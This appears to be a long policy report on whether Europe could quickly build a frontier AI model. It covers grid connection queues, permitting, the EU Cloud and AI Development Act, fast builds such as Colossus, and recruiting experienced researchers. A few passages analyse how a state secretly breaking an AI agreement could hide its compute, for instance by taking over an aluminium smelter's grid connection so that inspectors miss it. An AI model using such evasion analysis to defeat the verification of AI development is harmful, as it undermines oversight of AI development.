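Queues grow because a project that will never open still has grid capacity reserved for it, so the grid company tells the next applicant to wait for a new line. Britain long served applicants in order of arrival and charged little for a place. Mondaq's *The New Race For Power* compares this to a free option on future electricity, since a developer could hold a place without deciding whether to build. British contracts for future demand rose from 41 gigawatts in November 2024 to 125 gigawatts in June 2025, compared with a national peak demand of about 45 gigawatts.

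Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) reports that roughly 315 data centre projects now account for around 73 gigawatts of the British grid connection queue. Many of these projects will never be built. In an earlier survey, the developers of 71 data centres, totalling about 20 gigawatts, had committed money and made a final investment decision.

Ofgem's *Curate* (2026), a set of proposals from Britain's energy regulator, would make it harder to hold a place in the grid queue without building. Data centres would have to meet deadlines to keep their place, and those above 40 megawatts would also pay a deposit of £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt. Developers would get the deposit back once the site had power but lose it if they abandoned the project. A 150-megawatt site would need a deposit of £36 million to £107 million, a small fraction of the cost of its chips but enough to deter someone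 who only wanted to resell the place.

### How long connections and permits take

The energy think tank Ember estimated in 2025 that new data centres in Europe's established hubs (Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin) waited seven to ten years on average for a grid connection. Capacity Media's *UK rips up planning rules to slash grid connection waits* reports waits of up to a decade across Europe. In Britain, some investors face a 15-year wait, according to ITPro's *UK government to prioritize data center grid access*.

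| Place | Reported wait for a large connection |
|---|---|
| Europe's five established hubs | 7–10 years on average |
| Great Britain | Often 7–8 years, up to 15 |
| Netherlands | Up to 10 years |
| France, sites chosen for fast connection | 3–4 years, as a target |
| Northern Virginia, United States | Up to 7 years |

These figures come from different years and mostly describe crowded areas, so they exaggerate the wait for a developer who can build anywhere. They also show that American developers face queues. *BAAJA Will Make It Easier and Faster to Build Data Centers*, by the American environmental group NRDC, describes "speed to power" as often the biggest constraint for American developers too.

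Permits take less time than grid connections. In Britain, large data centres have been able to use the national planning route since January 2026. After developers prepare an application, the examination typically takes six months and the decision another three, according to Travers Smith's *Planning Data Centres In The UK* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) describes a draft policy that would create a presumption in favour of consent. The EU wants developers in all member states to be able to get all their permits within 18 months, a target it has set for 2030, according to Mondaq's *EU Tech Sovereignty Package*. Developers can apply for permits while waiting for a grid connection, so faster permits alone would rarely help a data centre open sooner if it depends on a new power line.

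### Why Colossus took four months

xAI found a way to start without waiting for the grid. In 2024 it moved into a disused appliance factory in Memphis, where the existing connection could supply only a small part of what 100,000 H100s needed. It brought in gas turbines on trailers and used large batteries to smooth out the sudden swings in demand that training causes. The local utilities added a 150-megawatt supply later. xAI ran the first turbines without air-quality permits, arguing that temporary equipment didn't need them. Residents and civil rights groups objected to the pollution, and the county issued a permit for 15 turbines only in July 2025.

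| Build | Time | Chips | Building | First source of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, first part | 4 months | 100,000 | Disused factory | Mostly gas turbines on site |
| Deutsche Telekom, Munich | 8 months | About 10,000 | Existing data centre | Grid |
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | Under 2 years | 5,448 | New, from prefabricated modules | Grid |
| JUPITER, Jülich | About 2 years | 24,000 | New, from prefabricated modules | Grid |

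The two fastest projects, in Munich and Memphis, both saved time by reusing a building. Judging by Munich, Europeans can install chips within months when the building and power supply are already in place. But all three European projects were small enough for the local grid to supply. In Memphis, xAI needed more than seven times Munich's 20 megawatts, and it could get that much power so soon only by using the turbines.

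### Ways round the queue

Old power stations and heavy industrial sites still have their substations and high-voltage lines. In 2025 the French power company EDF offered data-centre developers several of its sites, with about two gigawatts of connections, and said that using these connections would save them years. The number of such sites is limited, and a grid company may already have promised the spare capacity to someone else.

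Surplus electricity helps with price and supply, but a data centre still needs a grid connection. France exported 89 terawatt-hours more than it imported in 2024, about ten times what a one-gigawatt data centre uses in a year. Northern Norway and Sweden have spare hydropower, but local support for data centres isn't guaranteed. Norwegian politicians are considering licences for data centres and auctions for grid access, according to Legal 500's *Data Centres* (2026).

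Power from gas turbines would be expensive in Europe, but a government in a hurry could afford it. If gas costs €45 per megawatt-hour and a turbine turns 40% of its energy into electricity, each megawatt-hour of electricity needs about €113 of gas and, at €75 a tonne, about €38 of carbon allowances. The total of about €150 is €55 more than the German wholesale price in the spring. Running the 150-megawatt cluster this way would cost about €72 million extra over a year, while leaving its chips idle for that year would waste around €1.4 billion. Supply and pollution rules are bigger problems than cost. Buyers were already waiting years for large turbines in 2025, and a plant of this size needs an industrial emissions permit.

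A developer may avoid the wait for a new line by accepting a connection that the grid company can cut off at busy times. Britain's Connections Accelerator Service helps selected projects find such arrangements, according to the UK Government's *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand* (2026).

Training is well suited to pausing when the grid needs relief, because a team can save its progress and resume later. In the second quarter of 2026, German wholesale prices exceeded €300 per megawatt-hour in 86 of 8,736 quarter-hours. If the grid needed relief only in those periods, a site that paused for all of them would have lost about 1% of its computing time, or less than a day in a 90-day run. Local lines can be overloaded for much longer, so the actual loss would depend on the site.

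The saving on electricity wouldn't by itself justify pausing a data centre when prices spike. At the quarter's highest price, €747 per MWh, power for 100,000 GB200s would have cost about €157,000 an hour, roughly the hourly cost of the chips and building, which is incurred whether they run or not. The benefit of being willing to pause is getting connected to the grid years earlier.

Developers may also split a training run across several smaller sites. In Britain, they may soon be able to build their own high-voltage equipment instead of waiting for the grid company to do it.

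### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The EU's main attempt to speed up data-centre development is still a proposal. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), published on 3 June, aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. Every member state where companies are building data centres would have to choose at least one "acceleration zone" within six months of the law taking effect, giving preference to former industrial sites.

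The authorities would carry out the environmental and planning assessments for the whole zone in advance and issue one general permit. A developer would need permission only for what that permit didn't cover, and would get a decision within 12 months of a complete application. A single office would help with all the paperwork, including the application for electricity.

The fast-track provisions set no deadline for the grid connection itself. Governments would have to consider available grid capacity when choosing a zone, and make sure grid companies' plans took the zones' needs into account. This could help a lot if states put the zones beside strong substations. In a zone without spare capacity, a developer would get a permit in a year but wait much longer for electricity.

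The European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the bill presented their draft changes on 11 November. Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) gives mid-March 2027 as the provisional date for the committee vote and April for the vote of the full Parliament. Parliament and the governments then have to agree on a text. If the law took effect at the end of 2027, states would have until mid-2028 to choose their zones, and a developer who applied then might wait until mid-2029 for permits.

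Another part of the proposal could help a frontier project sooner because it concerns existing supercomputers. The Commission could give priority status to a frontier AI project in which at least three member states pool computing time. The EU would then at least match their contribution from its own share of the supercomputers, as far as it had time available. If the EU fully matched the GPU-hours that EFAI's founders are considering, the laboratory would each year have nearly three times the GPU-hours needed for a 10^26 FLOP run.

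### Giving one site priority

Britain has gone furthest in preparing to let some data centres skip the queue for grid connections. The Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025 lets ministers and the regulator change the order of connections and have existing connection agreements rewritten. Under the Data Centre Covenant of 28 October 2026, a new Ministerial Control Centre will use these powers for "strategic" data centres that meet tests on energy costs, local benefits and security. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *The UK Government’s Data Centre Covenant Explained* (2026) lists the proposed help, including spare capacity, queue places given up by other projects and, in exceptional cases, temporary on-site generators.

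The strongest measure would transfer another developer's contract for a connection before 2030. The government hasn't defined "strategic" or explained whether the developer would have to agree or would be compensated, and a separate document published the same day says only that the government is considering such transfers. Even a compulsory transfer would give the favoured site power only where and when the grid company could deliver it, so moving Loughton to the front of the queue would not have given it a bigger substation in Essex.

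In an emergency, a government could get power sooner by taking it from an existing user. The 50 megawatts needed for a 10^26 FLOP run is about 0.1% of Britain's peak demand. The easiest place to find it is an existing data centre, which already has cooling, though taking over private machines would raise the legal and practical problems described earlier.

For a larger cluster, the government could pay the owner of a big factory to close it, then take over its grid connection. An aluminium smelter draws several hundred megawatts day and night, and a training cluster also uses power around the clock. The smelter's site would still need buildings, cooling and different electrical equipment. Colossus suggests that a determined team could convert the site in months if it could get the parts.

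Governments also have powers to ration electricity. Britain's Energy Act 1976 lets ministers control its supply and use in an emergency, and Germany's Energy Security Act of 1975 grants similar powers. Legislators intended both laws for shortages. Using them to switch off factories for an AI project would invite lawsuits, and EU grid companies normally must not discriminate between customers. A voluntary deal with one smelter would probably be quicker.

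Germany showed in 2022 how fast a European state can build energy infrastructure when it feels threatened. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February, parliament passed a law that shortened environmental reviews and court challenges for gas import terminals. The first terminal opened at Wilhelmshaven in December, with a new pipeline to the gas network. Germany used an existing ship as the terminal, much as xAI used an existing factory and turbines. A project that needed new large transformers could not have been finished that quickly.

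A state trying to break an AI agreement in secret could not rely on emergency laws or visible construction, which would give it away. It would do better to take over a factory's old grid connection, such as an aluminium smelter's, because total electricity use in the area would barely change. Inspectors could miss the switch if they tracked only electricity use, but they would have a good chance of noticing that the smelter had stopped selling aluminium.

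## Does Europe have the researchers, and can it keep them?

Europe has far more AI researchers than a frontier project needs, but few people who have trained a frontier model. A team of 150 to 300 could probably build one if 20 to 50 of them had that experience. A European government could hire that many within about three to nine months if it offered very high pay and enough chips. Keeping them would be harder, because American companies could continue to raise their offers.

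### Users, researchers and people who have trained frontier models

Prosus counts significantly more users of language models in Europe than in the United States. These users help an economy benefit from a model, but they can't build one.

Machine-learning researchers and engineers can design neural networks, write training code and run experiments with published methods. European universities train them in large numbers.

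Far fewer people have worked on frontier training runs (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). They know things that papers often leave out, such as which small experiments give misleading results and when to stop a run that is going wrong. Meta's published log from training its OPT-175B model in 2022 shows why this knowledge matters. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months on about 1,000 chips. When training became unstable, engineers had to go back to an earlier saved version and change the settings.

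Mistakes like these waste more time when chips are scarce. A 10^26 FLOP run takes all of JUPITER four months, so a team that discovers a fatal error halfway through loses two months. A few people who had seen the error before might prevent that loss, but hiring another thousand ordinary researchers wouldn't.

### How many researchers does Europe have?

The most quoted figures on where the world's top AI researchers work come from MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, which identified them by their papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In 2022, 8% worked in continental Europe, 8% in the UK and 12% in China. Most of the rest worked in the United States.

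Half of the researchers presenting at NeurIPS in 2025 had begun their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

The table compares two newer counts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses data from Zeki, a British company that identifies people outside China through their papers, datasets and models. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) includes The Economist's count of NeurIPS first authors by where they work.

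| Country | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | First authors at NeurIPS 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | 1,810 |
| Germany | 48,520 | 210 |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | 230 |
| France | 18,820 | 103 |
| Switzerland | 9,980 | 129 |
| China | Not covered | 2,152 |

The four European countries together have about half as many authors and inventors as the United States, but only 37% as many first authors at NeurIPS, which is a more selective count.

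Neither count measures experience with frontier training. Companies keep much of that work secret, and Google DeepMind now holds back some sensitive papers for six months, so the people a state most needs may have published little recently. Zeki also counted 20,900 people worldwide in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies in August 2026. That total includes specialists in robotics and science, so the number who have worked on a frontier training run must be much smaller.

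European employers already struggle to fill advanced AI jobs. Negele and colleagues report fewer than 0.63 qualified candidates per vacancy in the EU. A government could still staff one project by hiring people who already have jobs, but this would worsen the shortage for other employers.

### Are researchers now moving to Europe?

The number of AI researchers and engineers in Germany grew by 65% to more than 17,000 in 2025, according to Science Business' *Germany, Netherlands and Italy gain AI researchers, France loses out*. The increase was 87% in the Netherlands, 117% in Italy and 38% in Spain.

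These figures come from Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), which compared online professional profiles from April 2024 and September 2025. An AI model sorted about 1.6 million people into three levels of technical skill. In a test on 100 profiles, it matched human classifications 80% of the time. The growth in Germany was about 6,700 people in less than a year and a half, which seems more than new graduates and immigrants are likely to explain. Some of it probably comes from people changing their job titles or descriptions as AI became more fashionable.

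Interface also found that, for the first time in its data, more AI workers moved from the United States to Europe than the other way. Science Business describes the people moving as tech workers in general, which would make the reversal weaker evidence about frontier researchers.

Zeki's data show a smaller change. America's net gain of AI authors and inventors fell from a peak of about 325 in 2022 to 26 in 2025. These figures are twelve-month averages, apparently in people per month. Britain gained about five, while Germany and the Netherlands each lost about two. The ten European countries in the data had a combined net gain of about four, so Europe has gained very little from the United States becoming much less attractive.

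BCG's *Global Mobility Has Slowed, but the Race for AI Talent Has Not* (2026) reports that AI specialists' moves between countries fell by 12% in 2025 and researchers' moves by 19%.

### Why do people leave?

Pay is the most obvious reason researchers leave Europe. AI jobs in the United States typically pay 30% to 70% more than similar jobs in most of Europe, according to Euronews (2026). The gap is much wider at the leading laboratories.

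| Job | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Senior AI engineer, all employers | $90,000–150,000 in the west and north | $140,000–210,000, before bonuses and shares |
| Senior engineer at a top laboratory | €120,000–180,000 | $350,000–700,000, including shares |
| Most sought-after researchers | – | Up to $300 million over four years |

Silicon Canals' figures for top laboratories suggest that American laboratories pay about three times as much as European ones, but the European range may leave out shares. Meta made the largest offers, in 2025, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) describes one of $250 million to a single researcher. IO+'s *Europe becomes the new safe harbor for global AI talent* (2026) argues that record investment now lets European companies match Silicon Valley salaries, but these figures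 don't support that.

Shares can matter more than salary, because an early employee of a successful American laboratory can become rich from them. European companies offer shares less often and less generously.

Researchers also want chips to test their ideas. Mistral trained its best model on 3,800 chips, while the largest American sites have hundreds of thousands. In *The silent exodus of the AI elite*, Marinescu writes that researchers are also drawn abroad by speed, growth capital and the sense that people elsewhere are building frontier AI. Europe's specialists are spread over many small centres, so they have fewer experienced colleagues and employers nearby.

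### Does talent follow money and computing?

The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* argues that talent concentrates where capital and computing power are abundant. Some hiring by American companies fits that view. In late 2024 OpenAI hired three researchers from Google DeepMind's Zurich office to open its own office there, and Meta hired all three away about half a year later. Euronews (2026) reports that the start-up Thinking Machines Lab has recruited engineers who worked on Mistral's models.

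In other cases, the researchers attracted the funding. Mistral's founders raised €105 million within weeks of leaving Google and Meta, before they had a product. They were already well known because Meta's Paris laboratory had developed much of the first Llama model. Prosus' *The Talent Paradox* cites this work as evidence that Europe has the talent. David Silver and Yann LeCun also each raised about a billion dollars for their new laboratories in London and Paris.

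DeepMind has had trouble keeping people despite having plenty of money and chips. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, it made about half of the research and engineering hires that Zeki tracked in 2022–23 but less than a fifth in 2025–26, Nolan reports. Mistral and Anthropic gained most from the decline. Current and former staff blamed large cash offers, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. Some had joined to do open-ended research and disliked having to build products for Google.

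A European project would therefore need money and chips, but it could also attract people by giving them control over their research. A government could offer this control in an open race, but a secret project couldn't let its researchers publish or even tell future employers what they had done.

### How large is a frontier team?

Technical reports usually list the people who worked on a model. The table gives approximate numbers from some well-known ones.

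| Model | Year | People credited |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 (Meta) | 2023 | 14 |
| Mistral 7B | 2023 | 18 |
| Mixtral (Mistral) | 2024 | 26 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2024 | 200, including 150 in research and engineering |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | 280 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 2024 | Over 500 |
| Gemini 1 (Google) | 2023 | Over 900 |

The longer lists include people who contributed only briefly, while the shorter ones may leave out staff who ran the cluster. Frontier models have also become more complicated since 2024, especially in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek is probably the best guide for a state because it was a follower that built a model close to the frontier with limited chips. This suggests a European team of 150 to 300 people. The earlier cost estimate used 1,000 staff because it also allowed for security, operations and several models in a row.

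Only some of the team needs frontier experience. The work divides roughly into data, model design, the main training run, cluster software, reinforcement learning and evaluation. With three to eight experienced people in each of these six areas, the total is 18 to 48, less than a quarter of 1% of the people Zeki counted at the ten companies.

DeepSeek's history suggests that a team can manage without experienced people if it has time to learn. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that nobody on the team behind its V2 model had come back from abroad. DeepSeek released V3 about a year and a half after it was founded, and its parent company had already built a large cluster. Mistral's experienced founders released their first model in about five months, though it was much smaller than V3. Hiring experienced people might therefore save a European project up to a year.

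### Hiring a team in a hurry

The fastest way to get a working team is to pay a company that already has one, such as Mistral. Mistral's latest training run probably used only about a third of 10^26 FLOP, though, so the company would still benefit from people who have managed larger runs.

Many of those people already work in Europe. DeepMind has research staff in London, Paris and Zurich, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in several European cities. Recruits from these offices wouldn't have to move their families, but senior staff often have to give three months' notice.

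A government could also ask its citizens at American companies to come home. EU citizens need no visa to work in another member state, and Finland processes specialists' permits in 10 to 14 days. American visa policy may help too, since employers must now pay an extra $100,000 for each new H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers.

But patriotism and political tension may not be enough to bring researchers home. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that leading Chinese-born AI researchers mostly stayed in the United States despite five years of worsening relations with China. European researchers in the United States have had less reason to leave.

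Existing European recruitment schemes target academics. The EU's Choose Europe programme has €900 million through 2027, and the European Research Council offers up to €2 million to a researcher who relocates, according to Granted AI's *Europe Is Spending €900 Million to Recruit American Scientists*. These grants mostly fund research, so they do little to replace a researcher's shares in a company such as Anthropic.

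Special pay would be affordable for a small group. Suppose a government pays 50 experienced people $5 million a year each and another 250 people $500,000:

50 × $5 million + 250 × $0.5 million = $375 million a year

By comparison, the computing for a 10^26 FLOP model, including experiments, would cost $0.5 billion to $2.2 billion. Matching Meta's largest offers for all 50 staff would cost more than that, at $3.75 billion a year.

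Civil service pay scales rule out such salaries, so the government would probably need a separate company or foundation. It could hold back part of the pay until the project finished, to discourage people from leaving early. Recruiting could also be easier once employees can sell their shares, usually about six months after their company lists on the stock market, because they then lose less by leaving.

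France's exit tax applies to gains on holdings above €800,000 when someone moves away, even if they haven't sold, which might worry recruits who own valuable shares. But Vijey (2026), in *Europe Keeps Exporting Its Best Tech Founders to the U.S*, notes that only people who have been tax residents for at least six of the previous ten years are subject to it, so someone who came for a five-year project could leave without paying.

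### Non-compete clauses and trade secrets

A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining a rival for a set period after leaving. California, where most of the leading American laboratories are based, doesn't enforce such clauses. British courts do if they consider the terms reasonable, and DeepMind has reportedly paid some staff in Britain not to work for up to a year. German law allows the clauses to last up to two years if the former employer pays at least half of the person's previous earnings during that time.

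A European government might therefore be able to hire a researcher from San Francisco sooner than one from London. It could argue that a national laboratory isn't a competitor, negotiate a release or change the law, but each could take months.

Trade secret law limits what recruits can do. The EU's 2016 directive lets people use the experience and skills they gained honestly in earlier jobs, but they may not bring code, datasets or confidential results. This distinction is hard to apply in AI, because the most useful thing a recruit knows may be that a certain method failed at large scale. A careful project would keep recruits away from work that closely matched their old jobs, which would waste some of their experience.

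In the United States, stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government can bring up to 15 years in prison. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI secrets to benefit China. Researchers who moved to Europe and took nothing with them would be in a very different position, but the risk of an investigation could still put people off, especially if they wanted to work in the United States again.

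If a European state broke an agreement, the United States could also forbid American citizens and permanent residents to help with its project. It imposed a similar ban on work for Chinese chipmakers in October 2022, and many American staff stopped work within days. Some Europeans with American residency would have to choose between the project and their right to live in the United States. Hiring dozens of well-known researchers at once would alert their former employers.

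### Can AI do the researchers' work?

AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, which could let a smaller or less experienced team succeed. The best evidence is METR's finding, described earlier, that AI's contribution to research caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. But METR studied a company with experienced staff, a great deal of computing power and better models than the ones it sells, so the finding doesn't show how much AI would help an inexperienced team.

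The leading laboratories' hiring suggests that AI hasn't replaced these people. Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for every one who left in 2025, according to Zeki. A quarter of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 joined Anthropic, which has some of the best AI tools. One explanation is that AI makes a good researcher more productive and therefore more valuable. In that case, AI would help a European team but wouldn't remove the need for experienced people.

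AI also can't speed up every part of the work. Suppose a team needs nine months to prepare, and half of that goes on coding and analysis that AI makes three times faster. The other half goes on recruitment and waiting for experiments to finish:

4.5 / 3 + 4.5 = 6 months

Even if the coding and analysis took no time, the team would still need four and a half months. AI would save more time if it also designed better experiments, so that the team needed fewer.

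Access to the best models isn't guaranteed. Negele and colleagues warn that the United States may restrict them more as they become more powerful, and the June 2026 directive showed that it can do so overnight. American developers' terms also generally forbid customers to use the models to build competing ones, which could hinder a European project even in an open race.

A state that lost access could still use a downloaded model. A tenth of JUPITER could run about 37 copies of Kimi K3, each handling many tasks at once. But open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, so the team would have weaker help than its competitors, and the chips running the model couldn't be used for training. A state breaking an agreement would have to rely on a downloaded model from the start, because questions sent to an American company's model could reveal the project.
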